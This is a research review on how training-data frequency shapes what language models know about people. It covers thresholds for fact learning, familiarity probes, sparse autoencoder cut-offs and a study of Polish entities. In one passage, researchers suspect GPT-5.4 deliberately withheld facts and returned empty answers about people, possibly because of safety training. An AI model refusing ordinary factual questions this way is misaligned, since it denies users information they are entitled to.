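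The theory also correctly predicted that removing some biographies can lift the remaining ones over the threshold, because each then appears more often. In one experiment with a 410-million-parameter model, accuracy was near zero when the researchers kept all the biographies or 62.5% of them, but about 40% when they kept only 56%.

### How often a relation must come up before it is linear

A relation is a type of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how frequency affects the way a model computes a relation. Take the unfinished sentence "Miles Davis plays the". The model holds a hidden state s for the musician at a middle layer, and after many more layers it arrives at a final hidden state o, which produces "trumpet". The steps in between could be very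 complicated. For some relations, however, a single matrix W and a single vector b give nearly the same result for every musician:

o ≈ W·s + b

Researchers call such a relation *linear*. To find W, Merullo and colleagues calculated how small changes in s affect o, averaged this over eight examples, and scaled the average by a factor chosen for each relation. In their main test, called *causality*, they edited the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead, and counted how often such edits worked.

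They tested about two dozen relations in three models, OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For each relation, they counted how often its subjects and objects occurred together in the training text. In the OLMo models they could repeat the count at eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for subject mentions and 0.59 for object mentions. Average causality passed 0.9 at around 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Relations that reached these counts early in training were already linear at that point, so the stage of training made little difference. The larger models needed fewer co-occurrences, which agrees with the results of Gu and colleagues, but three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends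 on size.

A model doesn't necessarily need 1,000 mentions to learn where the goalkeeper was born. These counts are averages over all the pairs in a relation and concern a simple form of computation that a model doesn't always need for recall. For example, stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and causality was just 44%, but OLMo-7B still named the correct constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples in the prompt.

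Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate, from a model's hidden states, how often a term had appeared in its training text. They trained a regression on measures of linearity and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten. For objects alone, such as "The Beatles", it was correct about 70% of the time on relations not used in training. The following table shows the results of fitting the regression on one model and applying it to another.

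| Count to estimate | Tested on | Measures of linearity | Answer probability and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object alone | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject with object | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject with object | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The second pair of rows looks better only because most of those counts are close to the average. Even within a single model, the regression was barely better than guessing the average when estimating how often a subject and object occurred together. That count is the useful one for a partly known person because it reflects exposure to a particular fact.

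Individual estimates can also be far off. For Princess Diana, who appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, the estimate was 5,826 when the regression used Prince William as the subject and 131 when it used Prince Harry.

### Facts that come out only sometimes, or not at all

A model may give a fact under one wording of a question and not under another, so the table of three footballers simplifies by marking each fact as present or absent. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, collected trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered incorrectly. They then reworded each question, varied the instructions and changed the settings that control how the model picks its next token. For 62% to 64% of the questions, at least one of these variations produced the right answer. The models answered the median question in this group correctly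 on only 13% to 17% of 30 rewordings.

Some of these successes could be lucky guesses. If a model had a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each try and the tries were independent, it would be right at least once in ten tries 40% of the time, and at least once in 30 tries 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings did not, on average, make the right answer more likely, which addresses accidental hints but not guessing. Guessing is probably a small problem for unusual names and a serious one for questions with few plausible answers, such as a footballer's position.

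A fact count based on one wording per question is therefore noisy. Suppose the model answers the six questions about the goalkeeper correctly with probabilities of 1, 1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.15 and 0. The expected count is 3.45, but a single round of questions could give any count from 2 to 5.

A model can also store a fact in a form that it can't use to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created 100,000 fictional people with six attributes each and wrote one short biography per person. They trained a small model on the biographies for 540 passes, until it could continue them almost perfectly. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. It answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on date of birth, which always came straight after the name in the biographies, but still got only 33%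 right. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also did poorly.

Varying the text solved most of the problem. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order. Different wording alone gave 41%, and five orderings of the same sentences gave 70%. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models trained on restatements, questions and implications of a fact applied it and combined it with other facts more accurately than models trained on one repeated sentence. The models trained on one sentence still often gave approximately correct answers.

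Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what had gone wrong. In the model trained on a single biography per person, a probe could predict the employer with 99.5% accuracy from the hidden state just before the employer's name, but with only about 2% accuracy from earlier positions. The model had apparently learned which employer follows particular sentences, without connecting the employer to the person's name. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly from the first position tested, before the biography had stated any of them.

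Recognition probes often use the hidden state at the end of a person's name. If a model can recite a fact only after the sentences that came before it in training, the name alone may not bring up that fact, and a familiarity score taken at the end of the name may not reflect it.

A model's ability to answer questions about one person also depends on how much text it has seen about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and asked practice questions only about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a version with more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. General text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect, so the model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies how to connect this kind of fact to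 a name.

By analogy, a model may be able to retrieve the goalkeeper's birthplace partly because it has read thousands of varied articles about more famous footballers. The analogy is limited because the model read the text about people with only one biography many times during training, whereas a real model may see the goalkeeper's article only a few times.

### How well current models know people of different popularity

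The Wikipedia text that Gottesman and colleagues labelled contains about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities, an average of roughly 55 each. The typical entity almost certainly has far fewer, because a small number of famous ones account for so many of the mentions.

Giordano and Razniewski drew 10,000 random Wikipedia articles, measured each entity's popularity by the number of statements on its Wikidata page, and tested 200 entities per popularity band. They asked models to list every fact they could about each entity, then compared the answers with facts from Wikipedia and up to 20 other web pages. *Recall* is the share of those reference facts that the model's answer contained. *Precision* is the share of the model's claims that the sources supported.

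| Wikidata statements | Share of entities | GPT-5.4, recall / precision | DeepSeek V3.2, recall / precision | Llama 4 Scout, recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 62% | 34% / 69% | 35% / 37% | 9% / 46% |
| 20 to 49 | 33% | 34% / 64% | 37% / 43% | 9% / 43% |
| 50 or more | 5% | 47% / 62% | 47% / 48% | 9% / 43% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 recalled more about the most popular entities, but the difference between the two lower bands was small or absent. This may be because the study left out entities with fewer than ten statements or with very short articles, so even the bottom band is reasonably well documented. The bands also mix people with places, events and other things. An average recall of 34% could mean that a model knows a third of the facts about every entity, or all the facts about a third of the entities and none about the rest.

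Recall here also depends on how much a model writes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 17% at its lowest reasoning setting and 31% at its highest, though its stored knowledge was presumably the same. It gave no facts for 90 of 500 entities at the lowest setting, compared with 15 at the highest.

People were the weakest of ten categories for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5.4 recalled 13.5% of the reference facts about them and returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model was deliberately withholding facts, possibly because of safety training. DeepSeek V3.2 recalled 12.6%, and sources supported only 29% of its claims about people.

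Current models recognise almost all very famous people. *When the Text Is Silent* tested three models in October 2026 on 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia articles over the previous year. The percentages for attributes cover only people the model recognised.

| Model | Recognised, most-viewed third | Recognised, least-viewed third | Occupation correct | Age correct | Country correct |
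|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.9% | 89.4% | 92.6% | 97.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.9% | 99.4% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.3% | 99.1% | 91.3% | 98.1% | 87.2% |

The least-viewed third are still among the thousand or so most-viewed people in the world, which is why two of the models recognised them slightly more often than the top third. We can infer little from these figures about anyone like the goalkeeper.

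Even so, many of these celebrities are partly known by a strict standard. If the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, a model would get at least one of the three attributes wrong for about 12% to 13% of the people it recognised. If they never overlapped, the share would be 21% to 23%. The questions were easy, with 16 occupation categories, six countries and five age brackets. But some mistakes about countries may not reflect missing knowledge, because a person's citizenship, birthplace and residence can differ.

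### What happens to the middle as models grow

Larger models generally recall more. Across ten open-weight models in the study by Giordano and Razniewski, a score combining precision and recall correlated at 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, recall rose from 5.6% at 4 billion parameters to 16.1% at 12 billion, but only to 16.9% at 27 billion. Among OpenAI's models, the combined score rose from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.51 for GPT-5.5, but fell sharply at GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Those drops came mostly from lower recall, and may reflect more cautious answers as much as missing knowledge.

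Gottesman and colleagues found that going from 170 million to a billion parameters helped with facts whose subject and answer occurred together in at least 100 passages, but made little difference for rarer ones. This may be because all of their models were small. At the rate Gu and colleagues measured, that increase in size would lower the threshold by a factor of nearly eight. A threshold of 800 passages, for example, would fall to about 100, so the larger model would still not learn the rarer facts.

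At the same rate, a model about four times as large would have a threshold of roughly 20 instead of 100, and would hold five facts about the goalkeeper in the table of footballers instead of three. A model about 13 times as large would have a threshold of roughly 5, and the amateur player would go from completely unknown to partly known.

Growth can therefore increase the number of partly known people. Suppose the number of people whose best-documented fact has at least x mentions is proportional to 1/x. Suppose also that everyone's best-documented fact has 200 times as many mentions as their worst-documented one, as is true of the star and the goalkeeper. If the threshold is T, the number of people the model knows at least one fact about is proportional to 1/T. It knows every fact only about people whose best-documented fact has at least 200T mentions, and their number is proportional to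 1/(200T). Of every 200 people the model knows anything about, it therefore knows one fully and 199 partly. Lowering the threshold by a factor of five makes both groups five times as large.

Real popularity may fall off more steeply than the 1/x rule predicts. Under that rule, 50% of entities with at least ten Wikidata statements would have at least 20, and 20% would have at least 50. The actual shares are 38% and 5%. The number of statements is only a rough substitute for the number of mentions, but if mentions also fall off more steeply, fully known people would be rarer relative to partly known ones.

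The expansion has to stop when there are no more people with enough text about them for a model to learn from. Until then, researchers who reuse a list of obscure names with a larger model should recheck the labels, because some of the people on the list may now be partly known.

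## What a continuous signal and a threshold would each look like

A model's familiarity score for the second-division goalkeeper's name could rise a little with each match report it is trained on. It could also stay at the level of an invented name and then jump to the level of a star. Most recognition experiments fit either possibility because they compare only stars with invented names.

### Three hypotheses

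Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a person's exposure, so adding 1 to x means ten times as many mentions. Let s be the raw familiarity score, which is the probe's output w·h + b before the sigmoid maps it to between 0 and 1.

On the *graded* hypothesis, the score rises steadily with exposure at some rate k:

s = c + k·x + noise

On the *switch* hypothesis, the score has only two typical values, and it moves from one to the other when exposure reaches a threshold t:

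s = low + noise if x < t, and high + noise if x ≥ t

The threshold can differ between people, perhaps because some names are easier to learn than others.

Under the *cut-off* hypothesis, which combines the two, the model has a graded signal in its middle layers, and a later component registers only whether that signal is above a fixed level.

In the earlier table of footballers, the best-documented facts about the amateur, the goalkeeper and the star have 12, 800 and 50,000 mentions, so x is about 1.1, 2.9 and 4.7. With c = 0 and k = 1, the graded hypothesis gives each player a score equal to x. A switch would put the goalkeeper near either the amateur or the star. If the later component applies a cut-off of 2.5 to a graded signal, a probe on the middle layers would read 2.9 for the goalkeeper, but the later component would treat the goalkeeper exactly like the star.

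The difference matters for anyone who hopes to use the signal as a warning. Under the cut-off hypothesis, a researcher could use a probe to tell the goalkeeper from the star even if the model behaved the same way with both. If the signal is a switch, the probe might not distinguish them either.

If the score tracked only the number of facts learned, it would rise in steps, one for each fact that crossed its own threshold. This in-between case counts as graded because the score takes intermediate values.

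### Evidence that fits all three

Famous people score higher than invented ones under all of these hypotheses, so even an AUROC of 1.0 doesn't favour one over another.

A histogram of the probe's final output is no more helpful. It often has a tall peak at each end, but the sigmoid function can create those peaks by itself. If people's raw scores are spread evenly from −6 to 6, the sigmoid turns every score above 2.2 into more than 0.9 and every score below −2.2 into less than 0.1, so 63% of the people land in the top or bottom tenth of the scale.

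Training on famous and invented names strengthens this effect. Once a probe separates its training names perfectly, multiplying its weights and offset by ten lowers the training loss further, and only the penalty on large weights limits their size. A researcher who relaxes the penalty will get more scores near 0 and 1 from the same language model.

Raw scores are not compressed toward 0 and 1 as probabilities are, but their distribution is informative only for names outside the training set. A probe with more weights than training names can usually give every famous name in the training set one identical score and every invented name another, so two sharp spikes in the training scores provide no evidence about the model.

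Averaging over people can make a threshold look like a continuous signal, just as averaging over facts can hide sudden learning. Suppose each person switches from fully unfamiliar to fully familiar to the model at a certain number of page views, and the base-10 logarithms of these thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The average familiarity is then 0.08 at 100 views, 0.50 at 1,000 and 0.92 at 10,000. The plotted curve is smooth even though no individual person is partly familiar.

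Rank correlations have the same weakness. If people are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 100,000 page views, these all-or-none switches produce a rank correlation of 0.76 between familiarity and page views, which is higher than the average Brzezinka reports for any of twelve models. Brzezinka reasons that the score behaves as a graded quantity if it tracks a continuous popularity axis. This fairly describes a whole population, but it doesn't show whether familiarity with any one person is graded or all-or-none.

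Researchers can also read a threshold into a gradual rise. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how accurately a model reproduced the bibliographic records of papers with different citation counts, and fitted a logistic curve to the results. It reports a threshold at about 90 citations, where the model supposedly begins to move from inventing records to recalling them. But every rising logistic curve has a midpoint, however gradual the rise. Going by the fitted slope, citations must increase roughly 4,400-fold for accuracy to climb from 10% to 90% of its range.

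### Why a feature can fall silent

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer more direct evidence of a switch, because their features are often exactly zero for unknown people. The blog post *Enumerating objects a model "knows" using entity-detection features* describes a search for pairs of tokens that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, treats as familiar names. The author settled for rough calculations because the evidence from such features suggested a sharp boundary. The search found "Harry Potter" and "Wall Street", but also "Serge Johnson" and "Kend Lynch", and the author guessed that at least half of the pairs were real.

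However, the exact zeros come from the autoencoder. Each feature takes a reading z of the hidden state along a learned direction. The autoencoders that Ferrando and colleagues used for Gemma then pass z through a gate called JumpReLU, which has a learned cut-off θ:

JumpReLU(z) = 0 if z < θ, and z if z > θ

With a threshold of θ = 10, a reading of 9.9 becomes 0 and a reading of 10.1 stays 10.1. No output falls between 0 and 10, so a histogram of the outputs has a gap even if the readings form a single smooth hump.

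*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced this gate to sparse autoencoders because the usual gate, ReLU, lets every positive reading through, including weak ones from inputs where the feature is absent. Lowering all readings removes these false positives but also makes the strong readings too small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains the problem with two overlapping distributions of readings, one for inputs with the feature and one for inputs without it. In its example, a ReLU that reproduces the strong readings accurately also responds to half of the inputs without the feature.

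Both explanations start from a feature that is either present or absent. If familiarity is instead a matter of degree, the same training will still set readings below some cut-off to zero. Training minimises the squared error in rebuilding the hidden state plus a penalty λ for each active feature. In the simplest case, where no other feature overlaps with this one, dropping a reading z adds z² to the error, while keeping it adds a penalty of λ. The best cut-off is therefore √λ.

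Researchers choose λ according to how few active features they want. With λ = 100 the cut-off in this simple case is 10, and with λ = 25 it is 5. If the goalkeeper's reading is 7, the feature is inactive in the first autoencoder and active in the second, although the language model is the same. Researchers can address this by examining the readings before the gate. If partly known people have readings spread between those of the two groups, the feature is inactive because of the autoencoder's cut-off. If nearly all of them have readings typical of one group or the other, that would be evidence of a switch in the language model.

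### Tests that would decide

One good test is to plot the distribution of raw scores for many people with nearly the same popularity. On the graded hypothesis, the scores form one hump, which shifts toward higher scores as popularity increases. On the switch hypothesis, they form two humps that stay in place, and the share of people in the higher-scoring hump grows with popularity. In the example with switches at around 1,000 page views, that share would be 23% at 300 views, 50% at 1,000 and 75% at 3,000.

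Noise can blur two humps into one. Two humps of equal size and width merge when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. Ashby (2024), in *On using the fixed-point property of binary mixtures to discriminate among models*, describes a test that still works when this happens. Suppose that scores are centred on 0 for unfamiliar names and on 3 for familiar names, both with a standard deviation of 1. At 1.5, both density curves have a height of 0.13, so any mixture of them does too. The curves for all popularity bands must therefore cross at that point. If a single hump moves from 0 to 1 to 2 instead, neighbouring curves cross at different points, first at 0.5 and then at 1.5.

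Ashby proposed the test for human memory, but nobody can observe the strength of a memory. The test suits language models better because a probe's score is observable. But it needs many names, and Brzezinka's graded dataset has 30 real entities per domain in each tenth of the popularity range, too few to draw a reliable curve. Two humps could also come from two kinds of people, such as retired players and players in this week's news, so researchers would have to repeat the test within narrower groups.

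Another test is whether the score rises with the fact count among people who are all on the familiar side. Unfamiliar people must be excluded because including them can produce a high correlation even when the score only switches between two levels. Suppose half of the people have no known facts and scores around 0, while the other half have three to twelve known facts and scores around 5, and the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 1. If the score is unrelated to the fact count within the familiar half, the correlation within that half is zero, but the correlation across everyone is 0.82. The test also needs more than five or six questions per person, or noise in the fact counts could hide a real relationship.

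The most direct test follows individual people through training. A researcher could plant invented people in the training text at different frequencies, as Gu and colleagues did, and calculate their familiarity scores in copies of the model saved throughout training. Gu and colleagues measured learned facts rather than familiarity. They checked that the jumps they found were not just a result of marking answers right or wrong, and saw the same jumps in the model's prediction error, a continuous measure.

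A sudden rise in scores would not by itself show that anyone's exposure had crossed a threshold. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) followed models as they learned synthetic biographies and found three phases. The models first learned the general statistics of the biographies, then stalled, then began to connect individuals with their attributes. The paper attributes the stall to the time a model needs to develop attention circuits for recall. If everyone's score jumps when these circuits appear, the jump reflects the model's general development. If the switch hypothesis is right, scores for people with more exposure should jump earlier.

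The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia would allow a version of this test with real people, because the researchers labelled the mentions of each entity. The labels are approximate, since they depend on score cut-offs that the researchers chose using a sample of 60 entities.

Testing the cut-off hypothesis would require repeating these measurements layer by layer and looking for one hump in the middle layers and two in later layers. Brzezinka found some suggestive evidence in Gemma-4-12B. Among famous athletes, a signal from the middle layers was lower for those the model declined to describe (AUROC 0.96). Among obscure and invented athletes, this signal hardly predicted refusals (about 0.6), while probes on late layers predicted them well (0.96 to 0.98).

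This fits a graded signal followed by a decision, but not a simple cut-off. If the model refused everyone below a fixed familiarity level, familiarity should predict refusals in both groups. Something else apparently contributes to the decision, even though steering along the familiarity direction changes refusals in both groups. The model either refuses or doesn't, so a graded signal has to become a choice at some point. Late layers that predict refusal may only reflect the answer the model is about to give.

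### The same dispute about human memory

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people recognise things by degree or all at once. In a typical experiment, participants study a list of words, then see a mix of studied ("old") and unstudied ("new") words and rate how sure they are that each was on the list. The researcher first counts only the most confident "old" ratings as acceptances, then includes less confident ratings one step at a time. Each step gives a hit rate H, the share of old words accepted, and a false-alarm rate F, the share of new words accepted. Plotting H against F gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it.

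In a simple threshold model, people remember an old word with probability R and otherwise guess, which gives a straight line:

H = R + (1 − R)·F

In the standard continuous model, old and new words have normally distributed familiarity, with averages d standard deviations apart. This gives a curve, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse:

H = Φ(d + z(F))

Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, combined the two. In this model, people either recollect studying a word or fail completely, and when they fail they rely on graded familiarity:

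H = R + (1 − R)·Φ(d + z(F))

The table shows the hit rates from each formula. The combined row uses values from one of Yonelinas's illustrations.

| Model | F = 10% | F = 30% | F = 50% | F = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (R = 0.54) | 59% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Continuous (d = 1) | 39% | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| Combined (R = 0.33, d = 0.42) | 46% | 64% | 77% | 88% |

Confidence ratings almost always produce curved ROCs, which were strong evidence against simple threshold models from the 1960s onward. The curves are also usually lopsided. Yonelinas attributed this lopsidedness to all-or-none recollection, but a purely continuous model can also produce it if old words vary more in familiarity than new ones. In his reply to critics, *Recognition Memory ROCs and the Dual-Process Signal-Detection Model* (1999), Yonelinas fitted both models to data from four of the critics' experiments. The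 combined model captured 99.91% of the variation and the continuous model 99.97%.

Later work did not settle the matter. *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007) describes the studies comparing the two accounts as almost unanimous in favour of the continuous one. Province and Rouder (2012), in *Evidence for discrete-state processing in recognition memory*, argued for a model in which people either detect a word or guess. Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, found strong support for the basic assumptions of the continuous account. In a more recent reanalysis, *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables*, only 23 of 47 participants were best fitted by the same kind of model throughout, and the paper suggests that the question may need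 rephrasing.

ROC shape can still be useful for language models, especially when comparing obscure real people with invented ones. Brzezinka's earlier study reported AUROCs as low as 0.82 on this comparison for athletes. A switch could produce that figure if the model fully recognised 64% of the obscure athletes and the rest scored like invented names. A graded signal could produce it if all the obscure athletes were somewhat familiar, with scores averaging 1.3 standard deviations above those of the invented names. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the switch gives a hit rate of 66% and the graded signal 36%, so the full curve could distinguish them even though their AUROCs are the same.

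In other respects, the comparison with human memory is weaker. Psychologists use ROC curves because they can't observe memory strength directly, but researchers with a probe can plot its scores directly, and an ROC curve keeps only the order of those scores. Behaviour can also conceal a graded signal. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* points out that threshold models of memory allow the underlying evidence to be continuous, as long as the mind sorts it into a few states before deciding. This is the human counterpart of the cut-off hypothesis, so a straight ROC based on a model's answers would not rule out graded familiarity in its middle layers.

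### What a linear probe leaves open

All of these tests depend on the probe's score reflecting a quantity that structures the model's hidden states. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a successful probe is weak evidence of this. They fed two numbers through a network with random, untrained weights and tried to recover them with a linear probe. The probe recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

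They then measured the reverse, how much of the network's activity the two numbers could predict. The numbers predicted about 20% of the activity in a wide random network and 99% in a network trained to make them easy to read. Their other tests check whether the probed quantity lines up with the main directions of variation, and whether the probe still works on a different kind of input. Six trained vision models did better than random networks but fell well short of a clean linear arrangement. The study did not include language models.

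The reverse test would probably be too strict for familiarity. Hidden states for names also encode occupation, nationality and much else, so familiarity could have a clean direction of its own and still predict only a small part of the activity. Checking whether a probe works on new kinds of names is more informative, and Brzezinka's probes transferred well between athletes, writers and musicians.

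Even a probe that transfers can distort the middle of the scale. Suppose hidden states follow a half-circle as familiarity increases, and five people are evenly spaced along it from end to end. A linear probe pointing from one end to the other would give them scores of −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1. The middle steps are more than twice as large as the outer ones, so steady growth in familiarity would look a little like a threshold.

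A probe can also produce a graded score from signals that are each either on or off, because it adds up thousands of numbers. If a model had separate switches for recognising the goalkeeper's name, club and league, a probe could combine them into a score that rises in stages as more of them turn on.

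## Familiarity scores across the range of popularity

Testing whether familiarity is graded or has a threshold requires scores for people at every level of popularity. Brzezinka's second study, published in July 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to collect them. It covers real people and places from the whole popularity range of Polish Wikipedia.

### How Brzezinka built the popularity scale

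Brzezinka used Wikidata to collect Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities with an article in the Polish Wikipedia. Each domain is divided into ten equal bands, or *deciles*, by article views over 12 months. Each decile has 30 entities, for a total of 300 real entities per domain and 1,200 overall. Each domain also has 60 invented names that follow Polish naming patterns and have about as many tokens as the real ones. Brzezinka searched Wikipedia for each invented name to check that it wasn't real.

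If the second-division goalkeeper were Polish, their short encyclopedia article would probably place them in the lower or middle deciles. The amateur player from the earlier table probably has no article and so would be excluded. The bottom decile therefore contains the least-read people who have articles, including some whose pages had no views.

The twelve models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and belong to four families. The Bielik models specialise in Polish. The two larger PLLuM models are versions of the general models Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo that were further trained on Polish text. Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are multilingual, with no particular focus on Polish.

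Brzezinka asked each model, in Polish, who or what each entity is, and took the hidden state at the last token of the question. The probe was trained to separate the top three deciles from the invented names, with 90 known and 60 unknown examples per domain. The other seven deciles were not used in training, and each entity in the top three was scored by a probe fitted without it.

Brzezinka then calculated the rank correlation between the real entities' scores and their page views. A value of 1 means the entities are in the same order by both measures, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

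### Results for twelve models

The table shows the average rank correlation over the four domains. It includes dispersion, the first study's measure of how few neurons carry most of the activity.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Probe | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5 | 0.351 | 0.367 |
| Bielik | 4.5 | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| Bielik | 7 | 0.441 | 0.405 |
| Bielik | 11 | 0.567 | 0.381 |
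| PLLuM | 4 | 0.294 | −0.002 |
| PLLuM | 8 | 0.359 | 0.280 |
| PLLuM | 12 | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| Gemma-4 | 12 | 0.092 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | −0.005 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 0.111 | 0.130 |

If scores and popularity follow normal distributions, a rank correlation of 0.567 means that the more viewed of two random entities gets the higher score about 70% of the time. This falls to 59% at a correlation of 0.28 and 53% at 0.10, compared with 50% by chance.

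On entities kept out of training, the probes for the largest model in each family separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.93 for Bielik, 0.90 for PLLuM, 0.87 for Gemma-4 and 0.86 for Qwen3. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the familiarity score is much higher for real names than for invented ones but barely changes from the least to the most popular decile.

Brzezinka also computed an AUROC for each decile against the invented names. The AUROC clearly rises across deciles in 27 of the 48 combinations of model and domain, and clearly falls in none. If popularity made no difference, only three or four combinations would show a clear rise by chance.

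In larger Bielik models, the probe's scores track popularity more closely, but dispersion scores do not. No other family improves steadily with size. Qwen3-14B has about eight times as many parameters as the smallest Qwen3 model, but its correlation is only 0.035 higher.

The comparison between PLLuM and its base models is more informative because each pair shares an architecture, a tokenizer and a size. The correlation rises from 0.102 in Mistral NeMo to 0.277 in the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.193 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.359 in its PLLuM version. Dispersion also rises, by 0.094 and 0.223 respectively. Brzezinka attributes the increase to the additional Polish pretraining, but the PLLuM models are also instruction-tuned, which could explain some of the change. The correlation also varies among models without special Polish training, since Llama's 0.193 is twice the value for Gemma-4-12B.

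Brzezinka's permutation test gives p = 0.0013 for the gap between the seven Polish-adapted models and the other five. This is the smallest possible value, since there are 792 ways to choose seven models out of twelve. But models in the same family share training text and methods, and Brzezinka suggests treating the sample as closer to four families than twelve models. With four families, there are only six ways to choose two, so even a perfect split would give p = 0.17. The base-model comparison is therefore better evidence for the effect of Polish training than the p-value.

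### Graded scores or a growing share of recognised people

Before building the new dataset, Brzezinka ran a pilot on the 336 real entities from the first study and found an average rank correlation of 0.75 between familiarity scores and page views across six models. Half of these entities were famous, half were obscure, and none were in between. A score that separated the two halves perfectly but ordered people at random within each would also produce 0.75, so the correlation is not strong evidence of gradation.

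To see why, put everyone's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance of all the ranks is 1/12. The two halves have average ranks of 0.25 and 0.75, and the variance between those averages is 1/16. The rank correlation is the ratio of the two:

(1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75

Brzezinka also reports that the correlation held among the famous entities alone. That would be evidence that familiarity scores are graded, but the paper doesn't give the size of the correlation.

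The new dataset adds people from the middle of the popularity range, and the averages fall to 0.57 or less. In Bielik-11B, the average score rises across the entire range. As with the earlier averages, this could be because individual scores rise gradually or because the model recognises a larger share of people in each successive decile.

The size of the correlation doesn't show whether familiarity is graded either, because all-or-nothing recognition could produce every average in the table. Suppose a model either recognises a person or doesn't, and the score contains no other information. If the share of people recognised rises in a straight line from 0% for the least viewed person to 100% for the most viewed, the rank correlation is 0.50. If the same rise takes place within the middle 86% of the range, the correlation is 0.57.

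Distributions of scores within single deciles would help to decide, but the paper doesn't include any. According to the paper, the released files contain the correlations for each model and domain, with their uncertainty. Brzezinka also released the code and the list of entities, so other researchers could recompute the individual scores. Pooling the four domains would give them 120 entities per decile instead of 30. They would first have to put the scores on a common scale, for example by measuring them against the invented names in each domain, because differences between domains could otherwise create false humps or hide real ones.

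### Popularity in the training labels

All of the probe's "known" examples come from the three most popular deciles. Brzezinka acknowledges that this ties the score to popularity by construction. The probe can use any trait that distinguishes these entities from invented names, including ones unrelated to familiarity. If most of the popular athletes are footballers, the probe may partly detect an association with football. A little-known fencer would then score lower than a little-known footballer, even if the model were equally familiar with both.

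The training labels could also create a jump in scores at the edge of the "known" class. If entities in the top three deciles outscored those in the lower seven in 72% of pairs, and the score were otherwise unrelated to page views, the rank correlation would be 0.28, about the same as for PLLuM-12B. This explanation fits Bielik-11B less well. Top entities would have to outscore lower ones in 95% of pairs to produce its correlation, and its average score also rises across the seven deciles that were not used in training.

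Two other results suggest that the labels are not the whole explanation. Brzezinka trained the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 probes the same way, but their correlations stayed close to zero. Dispersion, which has no weights to fit, has correlations of 0.37 to 0.43 in the Bielik models. However, Brzezinka chose the layer and the dispersion measure by how well they separated the top decile from invented names, and warns that this makes the dispersion results slightly optimistic. Neither result rules out the football explanation, since a model trained on more Polish text probably associates more Polish names with football.

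A cleaner test would train the probe on the bottom three deciles against invented names. If the most popular people still received the highest scores, the labels couldn't be the reason, because the probe's training data would have included no popular people.

### What a flat curve could mean

*Saturation*, where a model is already highly familiar with everyone in the dataset, could produce a flat curve but is unlikely in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. A model that fully recognised all the real entities should separate them from invented names almost perfectly, and these models reach only 0.86 to 0.87. Qwen3-14B also answers correctly only 16% of the time for the most popular decile. The sigmoid function can flatten a plot of average scores, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't explain a low rank correlation.

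Saturation may matter more for models much larger than these. A small model that recognises nobody would have a flat curve, and so would a very large one that recognises everybody. Only models in between would have a rising curve, so gradation on a fixed list of people could increase with model size and then disappear.

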